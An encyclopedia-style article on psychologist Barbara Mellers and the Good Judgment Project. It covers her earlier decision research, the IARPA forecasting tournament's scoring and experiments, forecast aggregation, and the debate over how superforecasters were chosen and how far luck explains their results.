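# Barbara Mellers and the Good Judgment Project

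## Mellers's earlier research and the start of the tournament, to 2011

Barbara Mellers is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies judgment and decision making, or how people estimate what is likely and choose what to do. She is best known for the Good Judgment Project, a university research team she led with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The team won a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Thousands of people estimated the probability of world events, and Mellers and her colleagues ran experiments in the tournament to test what makes such forecasts more accurate. The project called about the top 2% of its forecasters each year "superforecasters". Researchers who reanalysed the data in 2024 disputed some of the project's best-known findings.

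### Research before the tournament

Mellers had been publishing for more than thirty years when the tournament opened, and little of that work concerned world politics. According to her *Vita* (2026), she received her doctorate from the University of Illinois in 1981 and taught psychology at Berkeley until 1995 and at Ohio State until 2002. She then spent eight years at Berkeley's Haas School of Business. She came to the University of Pennsylvania as a visitor in 2010 and received a permanent chair there in 2011. She was president of the Judgment and Decision Making Society in 1996–97. Many of her early papers are about measurement and fairness, including how context shifts a rating, what people regard as a just salary or tax, and why the same person may rank two gambles one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them.

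The early paper nearest to forecasting is one she wrote with Michael Birnbaum in 1983, on how people combine a base rate (how often something happens in general) with the word of a source who may be wrong. An analyst holding an informant's report has much the same task. Birnbaum's textbook chapter *Bayesian Inference and Human Inference* (2016) explains the problem with a hit-and-run accident. Blue cabs cause 15% of a city's night-time accidents and green cabs the rest. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab was blue. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

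(0.8 × 0.15) / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85) ≈ 0.41,

so the cab was still more likely green.

Kahneman and Tversky had argued from problems of this kind that people ignore base rates. Their evidence came from comparing separate groups, each of which saw a different base rate. In their 1983 study, Birnbaum and Mellers ran the problem that way and also with the same people judging several base rates, and the two designs gave quite different results. In Birnbaum's later online version, which only illustrates the 1983 study, each participant judged every combination. Estimates clearly rose with the base rate but were not extreme enough. With 85% blue cabs and a good witness saying "blue", Bayes' theorem gives 96%, and the average answer was 78%. People seemed to average their evidence, so that a weak witness who agreed with a strong base rate lowered their estimate, when by Bayes' theorem it should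 have gone up. The contrast between designs makes it hard to defend a flat statement that people neglect base rates. It also leaves open the possibility that people can learn to use them better, which the Good Judgment Project later tested.

In the 1990s Mellers turned to studying emotion. Decision affect theory, which she published with Alan Schwartz, Katty Ho and Ilana Ritov in 1997, holds that the pleasure of an outcome depends on what else might have happened and on how surprising the outcome was. A modest win can disappoint someone who narrowly missed a larger one. In 1999 she, Schwartz and Ritov extended the theory to choice, proposing that people pick the option they expect to feel best about. The theory is indirectly connected to forecasting because the probabilities a person assigns to outcomes help determine how good or bad the result will feel.

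In a 2001 paper, Mellers served as a go-between for Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Kahneman and Tversky had found that people often judge a combination of two things more probable than one of the two alone, which is logically impossible. In the standard example, people read a description of Linda that makes her sound like a feminist, and many think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Hertwig argued that this "conjunction effect" disappears when the question asks for frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. He also argued that some participants took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone who is either. He proposed the wordings "and are" and "who are" to remove the ambiguity, and Kahneman disputed his predictions.

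To settle the matter, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) used what they called adversarial collaboration in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* In this method, both sides agree on the tests that would decide their dispute and carry them out with the help of an arbiter. Mellers was the arbiter (Berger, 2022, *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off*). Kahneman later wrote that an arbiter may be needed "to lead the project and collect the data".

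Asking for frequencies did not by itself remove the effect. With Hertwig's wordings, the effect disappeared once the experimenters removed the filler items from the list, but the two men interpreted this differently, so the collaboration narrowed their disagreement without ending it. In 2021 Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. The results were mixed, according to FORRT's entry on *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* in an online atlas of replications, which reports that the effect appeared again for Linda, with no support for the ambiguity explanation, but did not appear for a character called James. The collaborators had also thought their method was newer than it was, and in an *Erratum* (2001) they acknowledged that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had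 already done something similar.

Mellers came to see tournaments as similar to adversarial collaboration. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue in *Forecasting Tournaments* that rival camps could use a tournament to stake their reputations on predictions before the evidence comes in. Mellers has since returned to adversarial collaboration several times, once as a party to the dispute over her own findings.

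### Why IARPA opened the tournament

US intelligence agencies made forecasts constantly, but in 2010 they had little means of knowing how accurate those forecasts were. Jason Matheny, the IARPA official in charge of the new program, described the problem to prospective bidders in *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* (2010). The agencies' forecasts were typically qualitative and came from single analysts or small groups, and the agencies generally didn't quantify how much the analysts disagreed. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, so a forecaster who uses it is almost never clearly wrong.

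The formal call for proposals, IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), followed in June. It built on earlier research showing that mathematically combining many independent judgments gives better forecasts than individual experts or groups of experts who deliberate. Two simple ways of combining them, the plain average and the prediction market (where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens), had proved hard to beat across many subjects. Newer work suggested that giving some forecasters more weight, based on their past accuracy or style of thinking, could improve the forecasts further, and IARPA wanted to know by how much.

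Most of the call is therefore about eliciting and combining judgments. It permits training but mentions it only briefly, and the Good Judgment Project later challenged its premise that deliberating groups do worse. But IARPA let each team choose how to gather forecasts, what feedback to give and how to motivate people, except that teams could not pay for accuracy. This allowed a team of psychologists to run experiments.

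The rules made the teams comparable. Every team had to recruit its own forecasters, typically hundreds or thousands of them, and answer the same unclassified questions on subjects such as politics, military affairs and economics. IARPA planned on about 100 questions a year; 85 closed in the first year and 114 in the second. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. According to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the teams sent their combined forecasts to an independent evaluator each day. A team's score on a question was an average over the whole time the question was open, so teams gained by being right early.

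IARPA also set a benchmark, the unweighted average of forecasts from a separate group that the government recruited. Each team was to beat it by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% in the third and more than 50% in the fourth. IARPA funded teams one year at a time and warned that it would not renew those whose improvements were minor.

Five teams entered. Mellers and her co-authors later described all five as university-based, which slightly oversimplifies. Only two of the five prime contractors listed on IARPA's web page *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* are universities: George Mason and the University of California, Berkeley. The others are Applied Research Associates, Draper Laboratory and Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group. Academics did work on the teams, though, and the case study refers to scholars "from industry and academia".

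### How the tournament scored a forecast

The common measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Each possible outcome is coded as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. The score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave. For a yes/no question, it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer.

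*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of an event at 90%, and so the chance that it won't happen at 10%. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. Lower scores are better, so a confident forecast that turns out wrong is penalized heavily. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.5 every time.

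Because of the squaring, the best policy is to report what one really believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. Her expected score is

2[*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = 2(*q* − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The last term depends only on her belief, so her report doesn't affect it. The term before it is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If she believes 70% and says so, she can expect a score of 0.42. Claiming 90% to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.50, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.60. If the rule used absolute differences instead of squared ones, anyone who thought an event more likely than not would do best to announce 100%.

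This guarantee holds for forecasters who want the lowest average score. Those who care only about finishing first have some reason to gamble on extreme answers, and the Good Judgment Project displayed leader boards. IARPA scored each team's combined forecast, while Mellers and her colleagues scored individuals in their experiments, averaging each person's Brier scores over days and questions.

A single average hides why a forecaster did well. Mellers and colleagues therefore split it into parts, by a method that the forecasting researchers Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler had described in 1987:

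Brier score = calibration − resolution + variability

= (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *ō*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*ō*ₖ − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*).

Here *N* is the number of forecasts. Group *k* contains the *n*ₖ forecasts that gave the same probability, *f*ₖ, and the event occurred in a fraction *ō*ₖ of those cases. The fraction for all forecasts is *ō*.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency with which events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70% occur. The calibration term in the formula measures error, so 0 is ideal. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, and a higher number is better. Variability depends on the questions, regardless of who makes the forecasts. In the 2014 paper's example, rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson.

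In a hypothetical set of 100 yes/no questions, 30 turn out "yes". A forecaster who answers 30% every time has perfect calibration but no resolution, because she doesn't distinguish between the questions. Her score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. If she instead puts 60 questions at 10% and 40 at 60%, and 6 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 come true, her calibration is still perfect, her resolution is 0.06, and her score falls to 0.15. If she had sorted the questions the same way but said 0% and 80%, her resolution would be the same, but overconfidence would add 0.022 to her score, bringing it to 0.172.

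The formula in the 2014 paper counts only one outcome per question, while the paper's worked example counts both "yes" and "no". For a yes/no question, the formula therefore gives half the value on the 0-to-2 scale. The 90% forecast comes to 0.01 or 0.81 instead of 0.02 or 1.62, and the invented scores of 0.21 and 0.15 correspond to 0.42 and 0.30. Anyone comparing Brier scores between studies has to check which version each study uses.

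### Who led the project

Tetlock had the better-known record in political forecasting. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analysed about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts and found widespread overconfidence. The Good Judgment Project grew partly out of that study's limits. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the study had no open competition and that he had to promise the experts anonymity. Mellers had written with him since at least 1993, when they published on social justice. In 2011 they published an article in *American Psychologist* on how intelligence agencies might escape the cycle of blame that follows their failures.

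The project's own documents suggest something closer to equal billing for Mellers and Tetlock than press accounts, which tend to put Tetlock first. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* describes him as "leading an ACE team with colleague Barbara Mellers". Mellers lists the ACE grant for 2011 to 2015 as held "with P. Tetlock and D. Moore" (Don Moore, a Berkeley researcher). She is first and corresponding author on the 2014 paper, and Tetlock is last of thirteen authors. The authors credit Mellers and Tetlock with the concept and design in their statement of contributions, and Mellers with drafting the manuscript. They credit everyone except Tetlock with the testing, data collection, model building and analysis, and thank him and six others for critical revisions.

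This is good evidence that Mellers was a principal designer of the experiments and the main writer of the paper that reported them. It is weaker evidence about the project as a whole, because the contributions statement covers only one article about the first two years. The statement also groups twelve people's work together without identifying who ran the analyses, built the website or recruited the forecasters. A line in a CV names the partners on a grant but not what each of them did. These documents don't show whether the training, the teams or the elite groups of superforecasters began as her idea, Tetlock's or a colleague's.

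## The experiments on training and teams, 2011 to 2015

Besides sending IARPA its combined forecasts, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned its volunteers to different working conditions and compared their scores. Mellers and colleagues reported results from the first two years in *Psychological Science* in 2014. They tested a short course in forecasting ("training"), work in online groups ("teaming"), and elite groups of the previous year's best forecasters ("tracking").

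### How the experiments worked

The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Each needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of the volunteers, 83% were men, 76% were US citizens, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

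Year 1 ran from September 2011 to April 2012 and began with 2,246 people. The design crossed three training conditions with four kinds of group influence, making twelve groups. Some forecasters had no training. Others took scenario training, which taught them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. The rest took probability training, which taught them to start from a reference class (a set of similar past cases that supplies a base rate), average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, and extrapolate trends. It also warned them about overconfidence, looking only for confirming evidence, and base-rate neglect, the subject of Mellers's 1983 study with Birnbaum. Each course took about 45 minutes at the start of the year.

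The experiment compared four kinds of group influence. Independent forecasters worked alone. "Crowd-belief" forecasters also worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed. Team forecasters, in groups of up to 25, shared news and argued about their reasons on a website. The remaining 653 people traded in a prediction market, whose results Mellers and her co-authors left for another paper. The crowd-belief condition helps separate the benefit of seeing other people's numbers from the benefit of discussing them. The teams also had extra coaching in how to explain a forecast, criticise constructively and insist on good evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how well uncoached teams would have done.

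Year 2 ran from June 2012 to April 2013 with 1,648 people, most of them returning. The project dropped scenario training and the crowd-belief condition and reduced the teams to at most 15 members. It also took the five best performers from each of the twelve Year 1 conditions and put these 60 superforecasters into five elite teams of 12, a practice called tracking. Other returning forecasters stayed in their condition if it still existed, and the project reassigned the rest at random. As a result, some of the "untrained" people in Year 2 had taken scenario training the year before, which would tend to shrink the apparent effect of training. The project had no randomized comparison group of equally good forecasters working alone or in ordinary teams, so these data can't separate the effect of the elite teams from their members' ability.

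The two years included 199 scored questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could update their forecasts as often as they liked. Those who answered at least 25 questions received $150 in Year 1 and $250 in Year 2, with another $100 for returning. Accuracy could earn them a place on a leader board but no money.

### What training and teams changed

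Training and teaming each improved accuracy in both years. In Year 1, probability training worked better than scenario training, and scenario training worked better than none. Coached teams were more accurate than crowd-belief forecasters, who could see the crowd's numbers, and these forecasters were more accurate than people working alone.

Mellers and colleagues also compared forecasts made at different points in a question's life, using only questions that stayed open for at least a month. These are the average Brier scores for Year 2, where lower is better:

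| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Individuals, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

A score of 0.26 in the last column is equivalent to always giving the correct answer to a yes/no question a probability of 64%. A score of 0.16 corresponds to 72%, and 0.07 to 81%. The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as people working alone were in its last week.

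The benefit of training is harder to see in this table than the benefit of teams. Trained individuals were ahead of untrained ones throughout, but by only 0.02 to 0.04. Trained teams were slightly behind untrained teams in the first week and level with them in the last. In Year 2 the effect of training on these scores was statistically significant only in the middle period. In the analysis of the whole year, untrained people working alone did much worse than everyone else, which suggests that training and teamwork partly substitute for each other. A teammate can supply the base rate that an untrained forecaster didn't think to look up. Training and teamwork had combined better in Year 1. In the last week of that year, untrained individuals averaged 0.31, trained individuals 0.29, untrained teams 0.22 and teams with probability training 0.19.

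Within teams, people who wrote more comments tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2 in each year). It doesn't show that commenting helped, since keen forecasters probably comment more anyway.

Splitting the Brier score into its parts showed gains in both calibration and resolution. Training improved calibration in both years, but by margins that were only just statistically significant, and the paper reports a calibration benefit from teams only in Year 2. Training and teams had much clearer effects on resolution, so they helped forecasters tell which events would happen and did not just make them more cautious. Superforecasters did better on both measures than trained members of ordinary teams.

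Every group remained somewhat overconfident, though training reduced the problem. Overconfidence was worst when people claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of the time a question was open, and about 90% when made in the last fifth. The paper attributes this to a lack of updating.

The training seems to have made forecasts worse on one question. In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly the share of past four-month periods in which such an event had occurred, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the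 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. Starting from the base rate and adjusting for the time left is still a sound method, but forecasters who use it will sometimes score badly when an unlikely event happens. The project needed many questions because a single one can't show whether a method is good.

### Allowing for choice and timing

Because forecasters picked their own questions, a raw average could reward someone for choosing easy ones. Mellers and colleagues therefore standardised scores within each question, measuring how many standard deviations each forecaster was from that question's average. If an easy question has an average score of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10, someone who scores 0.20 is one standard deviation worse than average. If a harder question has an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.20, someone who scores 0.60 is one standard deviation better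 than average, although 0.20 is the better raw score. The main tests of training and teaming used standardised scores, but the table above gives raw averages, which don't adjust for question difficulty.

Standardising doesn't account for when people forecast. Someone who first answers a week before the deadline knows more than someone who answered three months earlier, but the method treats them the same. The researchers therefore ran regressions that predicted accuracy from training and teaming, then added the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question. Both effects remained statistically significant in both years. This was a fairly demanding test, because if training works partly by encouraging people to update, holding updating constant probably removes some of its real benefit.

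The regressions covered training and teaming but not tracking, where differences in participation were largest. On average, superforecasters answered 95 questions and made 7.8 predictions per question, while members of regular teams answered 61 and made 1.6. The controls therefore give more support to the claims about training and teams than to the size of the superforecasters' lead. A central issue in the 2024 reanalysis was how well such controls can separate skill from the way people took part.

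### Training over four years

The 2014 paper covered only half the tournament. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which Mellers and Tetlock co-authored, followed the training experiment through all four years. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, lead author Welton Chang had been a superforecaster before he joined the project as a graduate student.

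The course changed each year but never took more than an hour. In Year 2 the project merged the scenario and probability lessons. In Year 3 it added advice on politics, such as learning who holds power and what they want, and summarized the course with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. Chang and colleagues report in their abstract that training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over the control condition. The yearly figures in the paper have a slightly wider range: 10% for probability training and 11% for scenario training in Year 1, then 12%, 6% and 7% for the combined courses in Years 2 to 4. In this analysis, the two kinds of training were equally good in Year 1, whereas the 2014 paper had found probability training better.

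A gain of this size from an hour's reading is impressive, especially since it lasted a forecasting season of about nine months. Taking part in an earlier year did not by itself reliably improve people's scores. But the analysis included only people who attempted more than 30 questions, and the project couldn't randomize who persisted. In Year 1 that left 152 untrained forecasters but only 119 with probability training and 113 with scenario training. If the courses put off some of the less committed people, part of the apparent gain could come from the greater commitment of those who stayed.

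It is also unclear which parts of the course worked. In Year 4, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate, while the political advice showed no measurable benefit. But forecasters chose when to use each principle, and questions with obvious precedents may be easier to forecast. Trained forecasters also updated their forecasts more often per question, which accounted for part of their advantage in Year 1 but not consistently in later years.

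Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the advantage of teams also lasted, with teams beating people working alone in each of the four years. This is the finding that most directly challenges IARPA's premise about deliberating groups. But the comparison is between individual forecasters in teams and those working alone. Independent forecasts can still produce a good combined forecast if their errors cancel out, so teamwork may improve individual forecasts without improving the combined forecast by the same amount.

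### How the project combined its forecasts

IARPA scored the combined forecast, and the project's method of calculating it contributed a great deal to the result. The statistician Ville Satopää and the psychologist Jonathan Baron led the papers on the method, and Mellers was a co-author.

The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been accurate or put in more effort. It then averaged the forecasts as odds and made the result more extreme. If forecaster *i* gives an event a probability *p*ᵢ and has weight *w*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, the rule is roughly

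combined odds = [ Π (*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ))^*w*ᵢ ]^*a*.

The part in brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the odds. The team estimated the exponent *a* from past data, and a value greater than 1 moves the result away from 50%. The 2019 chapter calls the average a "geometric mean of the log odds", but log odds can be negative. The usual form of the method takes the arithmetic mean of the log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds.

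For example, three equally weighted forecasters give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%. Their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, and the geometric mean is 2.41, or a probability of 71%. Raising that mean to the power of 2.5 gives odds of about 9, or a probability of 90%.

This step, called extremizing, makes sense when forecasters have different information. Suppose each has found a different piece of evidence that the event will happen. Each makes a cautious forecast because one piece isn't much, so the average is cautious too, even though their combined evidence justifies confidence. If they have all read the same article, the average already reflects what they know. Consistent with this, Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) found in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that large groups of independent forecasters needed heavy extremizing, regular teams needed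 less, and superforecasters, who shared nearly everything, needed none.

Extremizing is risky if the crowd doesn't know more than its average suggests. Moving a forecast from 70% to 90% lowers the Brier score by 0.16 when the event happens and raises it by 0.64 when it does not. The move therefore improves the average score only if events that the crowd puts at 70% occur more than 80% of the time.

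### Prediction polls and prediction markets

The result of the comparison between markets and polls, which the 2014 paper had left out, also depended on the statistics. The project used the term "prediction poll" for asking people for probabilities, scoring them and combining the answers. Pavel Atanasov, then a postdoctoral researcher on the project, led the study, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), with Mellers and Tetlock among his co-authors. They compared the methods using forecasts from more than 2,400 people on 261 events over two seasons. They randomly assigned people to a market, independent polls or team polls, and excluded superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

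Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls in both seasons. But once the researchers weighted and recalibrated the forecasts, the team polls beat the market. Their lead was largest early in long-running questions. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10 to 20%. He thought one reason was that the algorithm could identify good forecasters after about twenty questions and give them more influence, and could also take into account how often they updated their forecasts, whereas in a market skill shows only as traders win or lose money.

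The result doesn't show that polls beat markets in general. The traders competed for rank rather than real money, and Atanasov noted that a market with thousands of traders and large cash incentives might do better. The type of market also mattered. Traders in the 2017 study could trade only with one another, so prices could become outdated when few people were trading. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared this design with one that used an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to buy or sell. In an experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, the automated version was more accurate, especially when few people were trading. Markets of this kind were statistically tied with team polls in Year 4. Much of the polls' earlier advantage may therefore have come from the type of market used in the comparison.

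### The margin of victory

Tetlock and colleagues report that the project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. It beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40%. The 60% and 40% appear to be reductions in the Brier score, as Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, infers from the published data. The 60% figure, which people quote most often, compares the method with the simple average of untrained people working alone, not with a rival team or experts.

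Accounts of the control group differ. Tetlock and his co-authors describe it as people randomly assigned to work alone without training. In *Superforecasting*, which Kokotajlo quotes, Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the project beat an "official control group" by 60% in Year 1 and 78% in Year 2. They put its lead over university competitors at 30 to 70%.

Tetlock and colleagues also estimate where the advantage came from, attributing about 10% to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, 10% to training, 10% to teams and markets, and 35% to the algorithms. These figures can't be added together because each has a different baseline. For example, the first compares the project's volunteers with those of other teams, while the last compares its algorithm with an unweighted average. Still, the estimates suggest that the algorithms contributed more than any single psychological intervention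 on the list, which doesn't include the elite teams. Recruitment gets less attention than the experiments, but Mellers told Luckbox that the project had simply attracted more people than its rivals.

IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after Year 2, so the project competed against rival research teams only in its first two years. In Years 3 and 4, according to Luckbox, its opponents were control groups, intelligence analysts and IARPA's benchmarks. Mellers and her co-authors later wrote that the project won in all four years. Some volunteers from the other teams joined its pool of forecasters at the start of Year 3.

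The comparison with analysts led to another often-repeated claim, that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence professionals with access to secret information. Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and Marc Koehler of Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, have corrected this account. They explain that the Year 3 study compared the project's combined forecast with the price in a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. The project was 34.7% more accurate across 139 questions. Its forecast drew on regular forecasters as well as superforecasters, and the company has no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

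The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, an analysis by Arb Research, attributes part of the gap to the project's algorithm and notes that few people seem to have traded in the analysts' market. When it compared the project's market with the analysts' market, the project's forecasters, who were volunteers without security clearances, did about as well as the analysts. The 34.7% figure compares the project's whole system with the agencies' market, and much of the difference may come from how each side combined its forecasts.

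## Finding superforecasters and explaining their accuracy, 2012 to 2020

Mellers told Luckbox that choosing the superforecasters and putting them in teams was "our best, strongest intervention". The project had both picked people who had done well and given them better teammates, and she and her colleagues then had to work out why the combination succeeded.

### Choosing the top 2%

The project took its first 60 superforecasters in equal numbers from its experimental groups. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018), which Mellers and Tetlock co-wrote, describes the selection rule in more detail. Candidates had to have answered at least 45 questions. The project ranked people on their average score over all questions, and when someone skipped a question, it filled in the average score of that person's group. A forecaster who did very well on a few questions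 and skipped the rest would therefore end up near the middle. If someone turned down an invitation, it went to the next most accurate person who had answered enough questions.

Because the project chose the 60 from within groups, people who worked alone without training got as many places as members of trained teams, who were more accurate on average. The 60 were therefore probably not the most accurate 60 people in the project. Three of the twelve groups traded in the prediction market, where individuals have no Brier scores, so the project must have ranked their members some other way.

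The blogger Scott Alexander objected to the way people talk about the result in *Book Review* (2016), his Slate Star Codex review of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*. He did not think the ranking was just luck, but he saw no evidence of a natural division between superforecasters and everyone else: "Two percent of forecasters were in the top two percent." Horowitz and colleagues, who worked on the project, likewise reported that accuracy varied so little among the top forecasters that those who just missed the cut-off were essentially equivalent to those who just made it. "Superforecaster" is a rank within one pool of educated volunteers, and a different pool or percentage would have produced a different list.

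### How much was luck

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, tested whether forecasters' accuracy lasts. They studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. They left superforecasters out of the main analyses because working in elite teams was such a different experience, but including them did not change the results. The study therefore gives evidence of lasting differences in accuracy that did not come from being on an elite team.

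After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers identified the 100 most accurate and 100 least accurate forecasters, who had attempted an average of about 15 questions each. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups' scores differed by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. People who did well on one region or type of question also tended to do well on others. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of items ranks people, was 0.88 out of a maximum of 1 across questions.

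Some of this consistency came from the experiment rather than from the forecasters' ability. Many forecasters stayed in the same condition for both years, so a trained team member would tend to beat an equally talented but untrained person working alone in each year. But a gap that continues for 174 questions is hard to attribute to luck.

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, the statistician David Aldous (2019) questioned whether the top scorers in a tournament are its best forecasters. He splits a forecaster's expected squared error into one part that reflects how uncertain the event is, which is the same for everyone, and another that depends on skill. The better forecaster will win given enough questions, but 100 may not be enough when there are many contestants.

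Suppose each of 100 events has a 50% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores 25, where lower is better. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, but chance typically moves that total by about a point, so this person beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. In a large field, several such people are likely to score better than the perfect forecaster.

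Aldous then simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and more varied questions. When contestants' typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points, the winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won. When the errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters were more likely to win, but less reliably than one might expect. The top ten finishers showed a similar pattern.

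He concluded that the project's assumption that a good result is strong evidence of ability "deserves some scrutiny". He also acknowledged that his model makes an important unrealistic assumption, that contestants' errors are independent. Real forecasters rely on much the same evidence and tend to be wrong in the same direction. The Good Judgment Project also chose 60 people instead of a single winner, and tested them again on new questions. The results for the 743 forecasters are good evidence that the rankings weren't mostly luck, but they don't show that the project found the best 60. Some of the people it passed over were probably just as good.

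### Abilities and thinking styles

Mellers was also the first author of the main paper on superforecasters, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015). It offers four explanations for their accuracy, which the authors think reinforce one another: cognitive abilities and styles, task-specific skills, motivation, and enriched environments. The authors conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

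According to a later summary in *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017), superforecasters scored higher than the average forecaster on fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge). They were also more actively open-minded, meaning more willing to consider evidence against their own views.

The study of 743 forecasters shows how closely such traits go with accuracy among forecasters outside the elite teams. Its main correlations are below, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means greater accuracy:

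| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Intelligence (combined tests) | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge (combined tests) | 0.22 |
| Probability training | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Number of questions attempted | −0.07 |

All but the last of these are statistically significant. The paper's table gives 0.59 as the correlation between the two years' knowledge tests, although the text appears to give it as the correlation between political knowledge and accuracy. The researchers also asked people whether they were more like a fox, who knows many small things, or a hedgehog, who knows one big thing. Tetlock had earlier found that foxes were less prone to overconfidence. Here the foxes were slightly more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.09, which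 the authors don't count as significant.

Intelligence probably matters more than the table suggests. The volunteers were bright, averaging 2.10 out of 3 on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, close to MIT students' 2.18. When everyone in a sample is fairly able, differences in ability explain less of the variation in results. Practice may also narrow the gap between more and less intelligent forecasters. The correlation between accuracy and scores on Raven's matrices, a pattern-reasoning test, fell from 0.22 for the first 50 questions to 0.10 for the last 50.

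Mellers and colleagues then asked how well they could predict accuracy from each kind of information. Test results alone gave a multiple correlation of 0.31, and knowing whether someone had training and teammates gave 0.34. Two habits, how often people updated their forecasts and how long they deliberated, gave 0.54. All the information together gave 0.64, which corresponds to about 41% of the variation in accuracy. The researchers note that the correlations would be smaller on new data. Even so, an organisation looking for good forecasters would probably learn more by watching people forecast than by testing them beforehand.

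### Skills and effort

One task-specific skill superforecasters developed was sensitivity to scope. A war is more likely to break out within fifteen years than within five, but people asked about one period or the other often give about the same probability. According to Slate Star Codex, superforecasters adjusted for the length of the period much better than ordinary forecasters.

Superforecasters also made finer distinctions between probabilities. Their accuracy fell when researchers rounded their estimates, which suggests that the difference between, say, 82% and 80% carried some information. Kokotajlo at first reported that rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points was enough to reduce accuracy, but later added that the correct figure may be 10.

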